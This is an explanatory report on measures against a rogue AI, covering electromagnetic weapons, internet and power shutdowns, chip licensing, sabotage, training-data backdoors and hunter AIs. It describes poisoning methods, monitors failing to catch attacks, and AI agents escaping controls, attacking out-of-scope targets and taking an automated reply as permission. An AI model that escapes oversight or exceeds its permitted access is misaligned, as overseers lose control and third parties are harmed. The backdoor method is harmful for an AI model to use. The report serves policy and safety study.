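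The study also assumed a single explosion, according to *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*, a summary by EEI, the American electricity companies' association. Vermeer's plan needs 50 to 150, so EPRI's fairly reassuring results are weak evidence of how well the grid, or the AI, would withstand such an attack.

### Enough weapons, and the harm to everyone else

The United States has thousands of nuclear warheads, so using 150 is possible, but they would also need suitable designs and missiles that can deliver them to the right places. Vermeer assumes that the government has or could get enough of these weapons to attack a small set of targets, such as all the data centres in one country. He doubts that it could get enough for a global attack, which he expects to take hundreds of detonations.

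Against known data centres, however, HEMP loses its main advantage, and cutting the power would do less harm to everyone else.

HEMP also seems unlikely to hurt a rogue AI more than it hurts people. Hospitals, water pumps and telephones depend on long cables and grid power, which a pulse is especially likely to disrupt. A backup of the AI's weights on an unplugged disk in a concrete basement is especially likely to survive, because the disk has short wires, no running power supply and some shielding. Better shielding in ordinary buildings would protect the AI's equipment as well as people's.

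The AI would be worse off than people only if it depended on a few large sites for nearly everything it did, and people could manage without power and communications for longer than it could. The second condition is unlikely to hold in Vermeer's scenario, where he suggests the self-sufficient AI might keep operating by using shielded robots.

Retaliation may be the biggest problem. Vermeer writes that without prior agreement, an American HEMP attack abroad "would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike". Other governments would see missiles coming and have minutes to judge their purpose. The pulse might also disable the radars and communications they needed to do so. The Soviet tests reportedly damaged radar systems.

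An attack on one country would also affect its neighbours. A burst at an altitude of 75 km, just inside a border, would expose areas up to nearly 1,000 km into the neighbouring country, which could draw in governments that had no part in the dispute.

The 1962 tests and EPRI's study don't help predict how a nuclear power would react to a pulse over its cities. The Americans tested over a nearly empty ocean and the Soviets over their own desert, so neither side had to decide whether to respond to one. Warning other governments would lower the risk of retaliation, but the warning would have to reach several of them at once, and a rogue AI with access to communications might learn of it too.

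### Microwave weapons against drones

A high-power microwave weapon beams strong radio waves that create unwanted voltages in a target's wiring and circuits, much as E1 does. The target may restart, lose control or burn out. Stopping a drone's flight computer for a few seconds can be enough to make it crash, even if the electronics suffer no permanent damage.

Microwave weapons are useful against AI-guided drones because they attack the electronics on board. The usual electronic defence is jamming, which cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that steers itself may not need a link. Some drones in Ukraine have a human pilot but avoid jamming by trailing an optical fibre that carries the commands and video. Microwaves could work against either type. Magyar Hírlap's *Mikrohullám az ukrán fronton* (2026) reports that Epirus, an American company, released a video in January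 2026 of its Leonidas weapon disabling a fibre-guided drone in a US government test in December 2025.

The British army carried out one of the best documented trials in west Wales in April 2025, using a weapon called RapidDestroyer. Defence Equipment & Support's *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms*, from the defence ministry's purchasing arm, reports that soldiers disabled more than 100 drones over the whole trial, including two swarms in one engagement. Each swarm had eight drones, according to The Next Web's *UK unleashes drone-zapping microwave weapon amid defence tech drive* (2025). The government gave the weapon's range as up to 1 km (Euronews, 2025). These figures come from the ministry that was paying for the weapon, though one of the soldiers who used it said that its range and power needed to improve.

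The ministry puts the energy cost at under 10p a shot, far less than the price of even a cheap drone, but this excludes the cost of the weapon and its crew. Thales, which leads the group of companies developing RapidDestroyer, tested an upgraded version in April 2026. The weapon brought down 80 quadcopters weighing 1 kg each, but Thales told Janes (2026) that it had attacked them one at a time and had not tried the weapon against a swarm.

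Leonidas has disabled more drones at once. At Camp Atterbury, Indiana, on 26 August 2025, it disabled all 61 drones flown against it over several scenarios, 49 of them with a single pulse, according to Epirus (2025). A reporter from Axios, the only news outlet present, also saw the 49 go down together (*Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds*, 2025). Epirus did not publish the range, and it arranged the demonstration so that its guests could see it well. A real attacker would choose the distance, the direction and the weather, and might shield the drones.

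Other countries have similar weapons. Morales (2026), in *Defense firm's EMP 'Dragon' weapon fries 51 jam-proof drones simultaneously*, reported that Ejderha, made by the Turkish company Aselsan, had downed 51 drones at once. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*, reported that in October 2026 the Pentagon chose four directed-energy weapons to field and test against drones at American bases. Directed-energy weapons include both lasers and microwaves.

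### Why microwaves cannot reach a distributed AI

The power a microwave beam delivers to each square metre falls with the square of the distance, so a weapon with the same antenna needs 100 times the power to have the same effect ten times as far away. The weapon also has to point at its target, with no hill or large building in the way.

A weapon with a range of 1 km can cover a circle of about 3 square kilometres if its crew turns it in every direction. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take nearly 5 million of these weapons, compared with 150 nuclear bursts. The weapons would also have to work against buildings, while the tests were on small drones in the open. A building with 20 dB of shielding reduces the field tenfold, which would cut a 1 km range to about 100 metres because field strength is inversely proportional to distance. This estimate is rough because it assumes that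 a server is as fragile as a drone and ignores microwaves that may get in through windows and vents.

A microwave weapon could in principle work against a rogue AI in one known building, but if the owner allowed a crew within 100 metres, the crew could simply switch off the power.

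## Cutting off networks, power and chips

A government could try to stop an AI without destroying anything, by disconnecting the networks the AI uses, turning off its electricity or disabling its chips remotely. These measures are fairly easy to reverse if they turn out to be a mistake, unlike a missile strike on a data centre or a nuclear pulse that damages the grid. But nobody controls the whole internet, and an electricity company cannot tell which of its customers is running a rogue AI.

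### Three routes to an internet shutdown

By Vermeer's count, the internet consists of about 200,000 separate networks that pass on one another's traffic. He considers how the United States might stop that traffic through the routing system, the domain name system, or the physical exchange points and cables.

Networks find one another through the border gateway protocol (BGP). Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours use these announcements to decide where to send data. If the announcements stopped, networks could no longer route data to one another, even if every cable and computer still worked. The most important networks are the Tier 1 providers, which own infrastructure in several countries and can reach the whole internet through agreements to exchange traffic with one another for free. If they all withdrew their routes at once, nearly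 all of the internet would probably become unreachable.

The American government would need to control most or all of these companies at the same time, and most of them are probably based abroad. No list of them has been published. If the government could compel only the American providers, it might cut the United States off from the rest of the world, but a widely copied AI would keep running both inside and outside the country. The outage might not last, because monitoring systems would detect a disturbance of this size and might automatically restore the old routes. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks and machines it controlled.

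The domain name system (DNS) translates the names people type into the numerical addresses that computers use. Thirteen root servers, run by 12 organisations, sit at the top of the system. Nine of the organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer suggests that shutting down the root servers may be more manageable than using BGP, since Washington would need help from only three allied countries. However, the operators would also have to shut down nearly 2,000 copies of the root servers around the world.

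A DNS shutdown would have very little effect at first, because many other servers store recent answers and network administrators often keep their own copy of the root file. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. By then an AI could have saved the numerical addresses it needed, while people would still rely on names because they can't remember the numbers. The shutdown could therefore easily do more harm to the people fighting a rogue AI than to the AI.

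The third route is to disconnect the equipment itself. Networks exchange traffic in buildings called internet exchange points, more than 1,500 of which are active. Undersea cables link continents and reportedly carry over 99 per cent of the traffic between them. More than 600 of these cables were active or planned in early 2025. A few sites handle a disproportionate share of traffic, so disabling 10 to 20 of the largest exchange points and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic.

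This disruption would last until somebody reconnected the equipment, which no automatic system could do. But a full disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every government. Satellites would still work, as would cables within each country and the private links that large internet companies have built to bypass the exchange points. Vermeer concludes that even if every exchange point went down, traffic would probably slow rather than stop.

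Slowing the internet would do little against a small model. The weights of gpt-oss-120b take about nine minutes to copy over a one-gigabit line, and would take about 14.5 hours at a hundredth of that speed. That delay might give people time to find some copies before they multiplied. Slower connections would hardly affect coordination between existing copies, since a message of a few hundred words would still arrive almost at once.

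### What a shutdown would leave running

Even a perfect internet shutdown would only contain a rogue AI, not destroy it. A copy that had its weights, a computer and electricity could keep running and operate any machinery connected to it locally. Before reconnecting the internet, people would have to be fairly sure they had erased every copy, either by hand or with purpose-built software, because a single missed copy could start spreading again.

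The shutdown would also hamper the search for the AI. An engineer in Warsaw who had learned to recognise it could not email instructions to a colleague in Seoul, and a software company could not send its customers a fix online. Many telephone calls would fail too, because they travel over the same networks. Teams might still communicate by radio, courier and any surviving private links, but only if they had arranged this beforehand.

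An internet shutdown would harm everyone else too. Vermeer lists financial systems, traffic control, public safety, military functions and the control of industrial plant among the activities that depend on the internet. Hospital doctors might be unable to open patient records held in a distant data centre or receive results from an outside laboratory. Card payments that need a bank's approval would fail. Ukraine's strikes on three Yandex sites affected only one company's services, but they disrupted payments and navigation across Russia. Vermeer expects a shutdown without preparation to cause "massive economic harm", though how much would depend on which functions failed and for how long.

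The case for a shutdown is therefore strongest early, when an AI has reached some computers and is about to reach many more. But as with bombing chip factories, a government would have the least evidence of the danger at that point.

### Cutting off one building or one account

Turning off the power to a data centre can stop an AI there without affecting the internet elsewhere. If the authorities know which building the AI is in, this is a much better choice than cutting off networks. The owner must also stop the backup generators, and someone must deal with the files on the disks before the power comes back. If the authorities know only which region the AI is in, they could black out the whole region, but that would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps.

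Electricity use can't reveal a small AI. A copy on one rented chip uses about as much power as a household appliance.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes narrower switches that companies have begun to build. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells one that can halt a single request, an AI agent or, in an emergency, a customer's entire account. The switch then blocks the credentials the agent needs to work. MuleSoft claims the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. The switch would probably be of little use against a model copied to someone else's server, because the copy may not need those credentials.

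Someone also has to notice that something is wrong. OpenAI overhauled its procedures after a group of its agents escaped their controls in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but an alarm is easier to design for an incident that has already happened.

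Anthropic's results are less encouraging. According to Axios, the company tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time and never caught 20. These attacks were designed for the test and may be harder to spot than ordinary misbehaviour, but a rogue AI capable of spreading around the world would presumably be hard to spot too.

### Chips that need permission to run

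If nobody knows where an AI is running, another option is to control the chips wherever they are. The Center for a New American Security, a policy research organisation in Washington, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips work only with a valid "operating license". An authority could then stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence.

An expiring licence is harder to evade than a switch that needs a command, because a smuggler who keeps a stolen chip offline to block the command would still need a new licence when the old one ran out. But licences take longer to shut chips down. If each licence lasts 30 days and renewals are spread evenly over the month, half the chips will still be working 15 days after the authority stops issuing licences. Daily licences would be faster, but a fault at the licensing office could then stop a large part of the world's AI computing within a day.

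The organisation acknowledges that versions of this technology already exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries would also have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all the most advanced chips, or buyers who disliked it would buy chips elsewhere.

Millions of chips are already in use without such licences. If the world's compute tripled every year and every new chip needed a licence, the older chips would still provide about 11 per cent of the total after two years. That may be too little for a rival trying to train the world's largest model, but a rogue AI that can run on a single chip would still have many unlicensed chips to run on.

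The difference between training a system and running it also matters for rules about how licensed chips may be used. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that if a dangerous system has already been trained, measures aimed only at training become less relevant and governance has to focus on how the system is run. A licence that blocked only large training runs would still allow that system to run.

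### China, Nvidia and the kill switch

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia and asked whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor, a hidden means of access. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed to calls in the American Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or could be controlled remotely.

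A few days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in a company blog post that a built-in kill switch would be a vulnerability, because hackers and hostile states could find and use it. He compared it to the Clipper chip, an encryption device the American government promoted in the 1990s. The chip gave the authorities a way to read encrypted messages, and researchers found serious flaws in it. Reber accepted features that let people find or erase a lost phone, because the owner chooses whether to use them.

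Nvidia's security argument is a good one, even though the company wanted to keep its Chinese customers, who would be unlikely to buy chips that Washington could turn off. If one secret key could disable chips in hospitals, armies and AI companies, anyone who stole the key could disable them too. In a loss of control, the rogue AI might steal the key and disable the chips its opponents were using.

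The argument has much less force against a check that reports where a chip is and can't turn it off. One method sends a signal to the chip from a trusted server and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay puts a limit on the distance:

300,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within a hundredth of a second must be within 1,500 km of it, so it cannot be on the Chinese mainland. A slower reply proves little, since the chip may be in China or just have a poor connection. The method also requires the chip to prove its identity, because otherwise a different chip in Singapore could answer for it.

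Supporters of the Chip Security Act, the main American bill on the subject, say that built-in checks would make chips safer. According to a version submitted to the House Rules Committee (2025), the checks would help protect chips from tampering. By helping to detect smuggling, the checks might also let the United States relax its export rules and send friendly countries more chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, notes that the bill now includes a clause to ensure that the required mechanisms do not affect how chips function.

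Nvidia has since moved some way towards the supporters' position on tracking. At the end of November 2026 it said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. The US Commerce Department could audit the results, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, under 1 per cent of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide by late 2025, though the two counts differ somewhat in method.

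### The Chip Security Act

News reports often describe the bill as more demanding than its text is. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) write in *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* that the bill would require chipmakers to track advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users. The version in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, gives the Commerce Department more choice. Its list of acceptable mechanisms includes timed signals, but also inspections of the buyer's site and statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for.

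The amendment says that nothing in it directs the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area). With this provision, the sponsors have largely answered Nvidia's objection for now. But the amendment does not ban kill switches. The department would also have to study ways of preventing unauthorised use of chips, including whether they introduced new vulnerabilities, and could later require stronger mechanisms.

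In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the chip security bill by 42 votes to 0, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reported. The Senate put a version into its draft of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports and chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the White House had discussed the three measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them.

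Support grew that month after reports that American officials suspected an executive at Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies this. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that computers containing the company's chips had been smuggled into China. He said the company had not knowingly diverted any and that the supply chain was too complicated to follow, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A government looking for a rogue AI would also struggle if Nvidia cannot say where its chips are.

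The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, backed the chip measures for the first time that day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). None of the measures had yet become law. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI safety, gave up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the pending measures would pass.

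If Congress adopted Huizenga's text, the United States would still have no way to turn off a rogue AI's chips. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, where many of the largest data centres are. A provision that lets the Commerce Department keep a record of exported AI chips, with the location and current user of each, would be more useful in an emergency. Officials who suspected that an AI had spread to foreign data centres could use the record to decide whom to call and which buildings to ask about. They would have to keep it very secure, because a state planning to bomb those data centres could use it too.

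## Corrupting or deceiving a model

An attacker can make an AI system fail while its chips, power and network connections all work, by tampering with its training, altering its weights afterwards, or showing the finished model something it misreads. A government might prefer these methods to bombing because the victim may mistake the result for an ordinary fault. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

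### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was reportedly part of a secret American and Israeli campaign against Iran's nuclear facilities, though neither government has acknowledged the campaign. The plant at Natanz enriched uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin at supersonic speed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Stuxnet likely took out 1000 Iranian nuclear fuel centrifuges* explains that Stuxnet changed the settings of devices that control motor speed. The settings it looked for matched those of Iran's IR-1 centrifuge, which suggests that its makers were targeting this type of plant.

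In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) judged in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Stuxnet could have broken them. The plant had about 9,000 centrifuges, and USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* puts their usual failure rate at about 10 per cent, or roughly 900, a year. Iran therefore lost about as many centrifuges as it would normally lose in a year, but in a much shorter time. The engineers must have seen that something was wrong, but Albright and colleagues thought the engineers were unlikely to know what it was, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

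VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, several months after the breakages. In August, Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw that Stuxnet had exploited.

Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme only modestly. Albright and colleagues found that many groups of centrifuges had shut down for months and that the plant had expanded more slowly. But according to a passage quoted in Iran Times, Stuxnet did not "even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. The lost machines were still hard to replace, because Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total.

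Sabotage of an AI project could stay hidden for similar reasons. Chips in a large training run fail from time to time, and engineers may spend weeks looking for an innocent explanation. Like Iran's enriched uranium, a developer's existing checkpoints would remain after an attack on the equipment that produced them. However, a saboteur who interferes with the training itself may spoil the checkpoints too.

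### Poisoning the training data

An attacker can poison a model's training data without breaking into the developer's computers. Developers collect much of their text from the public web, so an attacker can publish documents there and hope the developer collects them. The documents may create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The developer's ordinary tests will probably miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

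Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Poisoning would then get harder as models grow, since larger models learn from more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

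Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (essentially, a model's weights). Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens (fragments of words) per parameter. The other half, all in the two smallest sizes, were trained on half or twice as much text per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. The researchers trained every combination three times.

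A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked reliably at every size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so the poisoned share of the largest models' training data was:

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent

The researchers judged the gibberish by its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

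The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training that shapes how a model responds to its users. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack on Llama.

These results remove one reason to think the largest models are safe from poisoning, but nobody has shown that an outsider could poison a guarded frontier project this way. Even the fairly small gpt-oss-120b is about nine times the size of the largest model in the experiment. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers give a model before release. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model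 kept training on clean text. Producing gibberish is also simple to learn, and the researchers do not know whether a more complicated behaviour, such as an AI agent sabotaging its user's work in certain situations, would take more documents.

A backdoor would do little to delay a rival's project, because the model trains normally and seems to work. It could be more useful against a rival's army that relied on the model, if the attacker could get the trigger into the model's input at the right moment. The backdoor could last as long as the model stayed in use, and could reappear in later models trained on the same data. But poisoned web pages are available to every developer, so an attacker might also poison the models its own side uses.

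In principle, a developer could plant a backdoor in its own model so that a secret phrase would make it produce gibberish if it ever escaped. People would then have to get the phrase to every copy, and a model that could retrain itself might remove the backdoor.

### Tampering with training and weights

To change a model's weights directly, an attacker must break into the servers that hold them or get help from an insider. Large random changes would soon make the model produce nonsense, and its users would complain. Smaller, carefully chosen changes might leave it working but unreliable.

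Developers can quickly repair damage to a finished model if they notice it. They can detect altered weights by comparing a short digital fingerprint of the file with that of the original, then replace the altered file with a clean copy. For a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, this could take minutes.

Tampering is harder to spot during training, because the weights are supposed to change constantly and there is no finished copy to compare them with. Suppose a saboteur starts corrupting a training run on day 30, and the engineers realise this on day 70. They have to go back to the checkpoint from day 30 and lose 40 days of work, plus the time it takes to find the cause. If they have kept only recent checkpoints, they lose all 70 days. Developers track how well a model is learning, so a saboteur who did enough damage to ruin the model would risk being found out early.

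Researchers have shown that parts of such an attack are possible. *America's Endangered AI* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay copied on QOSHE, describes two discoveries from 2025. A University of Toronto team demonstrated a hardware attack on Nvidia's AI chips that would distort the calculations used in training. The security company Wiz found a flaw that let attackers run malicious software on an Nvidia server, which could have allowed them to steal weights or manipulate a model's answers. There is no evidence that anyone exploited either weakness before the researchers found it. Neither discovery involved breaking into a guarded frontier project, which would be a separate and probably harder task.

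The essay suggests that companies check a small sample of a model's answers by running the same requests again on a trusted, isolated system. If tampering has changed one answer in 1,000, and the check recognises every changed answer it sees, a sample of 3,000 would catch at least one about 95 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This would not reveal poisoned training data, since the trusted copy would have learned from the same documents and give the same answers. It would also miss a backdoor that nobody had triggered yet.

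### Insiders and cheap sabotage in American data centres

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) contains the most detailed public claims about how easily someone could sabotage an American AI project. Harris and Harris are brothers who work at Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI and security. Over a year they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers and employees of AI companies.

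They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI developers. They described Chinese officials pressuring people with relatives or property in China, for example by threatening a relative's medical care or career. A senior researcher at one developer told them that well over half of its researchers were born abroad. That figure gives some idea of how many people a foreign government might try to pressure, but it is not evidence that any gave in.

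An insider may not need unusual privileges if a company's controls are weak. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two security flaws that together would have let someone copy the weights of the company's most valuable model. He said the company left both flaws open for months after staff reported them. In the TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo quotes OpenAI's reply that the claims "appear outdated".

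Harris and Harris also considered physical sabotage, which would stop a model's training by breaking equipment. In November 2024 they visited a data centre worth about $2 billion with former special forces soldiers and intelligence officers. One former operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. When they asked the site's head of security how long repairs would take, he replied, "A year? Six months at least."

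The long delay comes mainly from waiting for spare parts. Some critical components have waiting lists of several years, and many come from China, which might be slow to supply a competitor. But an operator told Harris and Harris that the owner could block the cheapest versions of the attack with simple, inexpensive additions to the building.

Outsiders can check very little of this, because the published version leaves out the method of attack and most of the interviewees are anonymous. Perrigo also saw only a redacted version. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, told Perrigo he agreed that Chinese intelligence outmatches the defences of American AI companies, but his comment does not confirm the particular attack.

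The repair time is the easiest part to believe. Two of Amazon's damaged sites in the Gulf were still mostly offline more than six months after the first Iranian strikes, although fire, water and a war also slowed repairs there. The $20,000 price is much less certain, because it is one person's estimate and applies only if the attacker already has the right parts.

The US government has been slow to treat the problem as a national security issue. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (American Security Project, June 2026) reported that the data centre industry still lacked official status as critical infrastructure, which brings federal help with security.

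### Misleading a working model

An attacker can mislead a trained model just by controlling part of its input. The model does not change, so it works normally again once the misleading input is gone. If the model is steering a weapon, though, misleading it for a few seconds may be enough for the attacker.

Matt Turek of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, described two versions of this attack, as reported in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). In one, the attacker adds a pattern of noise to the data from a camera or other sensor, which requires some access to that data. In the other, the attacker puts a specially designed sticker on an object. The AI may then fail to notice the object, or it may mistake a tank for a school bus. Turek said attackers can sometimes design such stickers if they know the algorithm they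 want to fool.

In the standard physical example, an old experiment, researchers altered a stop sign in a way that would not confuse a human driver, but image-recognition software read it as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. DARPA (2019) warned that a self-driving car making this mistake would accelerate through the junction.

A tank would be much harder to disguise in this way than a stop sign. A stop sign stays in place, and drivers approach it from a predictable direction. A drone may see the tank from any side, at different distances and in changing light, and mud may cover the sticker. If the drone also has a heat camera or radar, a sticker designed for an ordinary camera may have no effect. The tank's crew would also struggle to test the sticker, because they would rarely have the enemy's software.

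The drone's operators might not notice the deception either, because a drone that flies past a disguised tank may look as if it failed to find a target. A person who checks the pictures before the drone attacks would probably still recognise the tank, so the trick is most useful against weapons that choose their own targets.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on attacks of this kind. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), began in 2019. According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences tended to work only against the particular attack they were designed for, so the programme looked for defences against broad categories of attack. It produced a virtual testbed for comparing defences, a set of software tools, and a collection of images for studying stickers in realistic scenes.

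DARPA made these tools public so that others could use them to protect their systems. The tools are also dual use, because an attacker can use them to test many attacks against a defence and may find one that gets through.

GARD was nearly over by March 2024. DARPA had passed some of the programme's tools to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which spreads AI through the American armed forces. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD for the 2024 budget year and nothing for 2025. Turek described the resulting defences as state of the art, though his own agency, DARPA, had funded them.

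The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), examines whether the attacks would work in combat. Researchers have mostly tried them in simulations or controlled conditions. DARPA's *SABER* says that they "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and that the risks to AI systems on the battlefield are therefore largely unknown.

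SABER is setting up a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. The team will attack self-driving ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, explains in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody has fully explored how an enemy could combine different kinds of attack. The contractors will therefore work on cyberattacks and electronic warfare as well as physical tricks, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

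The red team will have some advantages over a real enemy. DARPA said in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a list of answers to bidders' questions, that the red team would receive details of the vehicles. An enemy might have to steal this information or capture a vehicle. A less well-informed enemy might therefore be unable to repeat any success the red team has.

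DARPA planned SABER as a 24-month programme, and much of the work started only in 2026. The arms manufacturer BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in February. Lockheed Martin received one worth up to $4.7 million the same month, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

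DARPA does not appear to have published any results. BAE's contract lasts two years, according to HigherGov, so its work may continue until early 2028. SABER set out to test vehicles that could enter service within one to three years, and some may be in use before the tests end.

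## AI programs built to hunt other AI

If a rogue AI had copied itself to thousands of machines, people could not remove it by hand quickly enough. Vermeer's third option, besides a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) and an internet shutdown, is to use other AI programs against it. Digital vermin would multiply and use up the computing resources the rogue AI needs, while hunter/killer AI would find and delete it. Neither exists, and Vermeer calls both highly speculative.

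### Digital vermin

Vermeer credits the idea to Edward Geist, a RAND colleague, who imagined digital organisms that escaped from a simulation and "went feral" on real computers. In Vermeer's version, people would release them on purpose. He compares the rogue AI to a new form of life taking over an ecosystem, the world's computers, and the vermin to pests that compete with it for food.

Each copy of the vermin would get into a computer, fill it with useless calculations and spread to the next one. Criminals already do something similar when they secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

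The vermin could also take up memory that the AI needs. For example, gpt-oss-120b would no longer fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip if vermin had taken a third of the memory. But the vermin would also interfere with the work of the computer's owner, which might be a hospital. And they would leave any copy of the weights on the disk untouched, so the AI could start again once someone removed the vermin. At best, digital vermin would disrupt a rogue AI while people looked for a way to eradicate it.

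### What the two tools would need

Both tools would need to be very good at breaking into computers and staying there. Vermeer thinks this is realistic, because if a rogue AI had these skills, people could presumably build a tool that had them too. But he assumes that the rogue AI has not made its machines immune to such a tool. This is a big assumption, since an AI that had broken into a computer would have good reason to fix the flaw it had used and keep others out.

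Digital vermin would also have to rewrite themselves to suit unfamiliar computers and survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. Vermeer is unsure that they could, because a capable enough AI might adapt faster and wipe them out. Ideally, the vermin would have a kill switch so that people could get rid of them after the crisis.

A hunter program would have the harder job of disrupting, containing or removing an opponent that adapts and may have a lot of compute. It would also have to stay under human control, or at least reliably pursue human aims.

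Vermeer describes both as tool AI, meaning narrow systems with little or no ability to act on their own. That is hard to reconcile with a program that breaks into strangers' computers and decides for itself how to fight what it finds there.

### Winning without losing control

Vermeer suspects that no hunter could be both strong enough to win and safe enough to release, because it may need as much independence as the rogue AI it is fighting. If the hunter needed human approval for every step, the rogue AI could act first, but a hunter that could act alone would be a second powerful AI spreading across the world's computers. Vermeer considers pairing the hunter with guardrail AI, a system that would keep it within limits, but those limits might also make it lose.

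Recent tests partly support his doubts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a simulated security test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model went beyond the permitted targets and completed an attack on outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

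AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

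AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI normally uses to block such attacks, and Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. A hunter would also have to run without such filters, because it would be built to break into computers.

Agents have also overstepped outside simulations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed the same month that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests.

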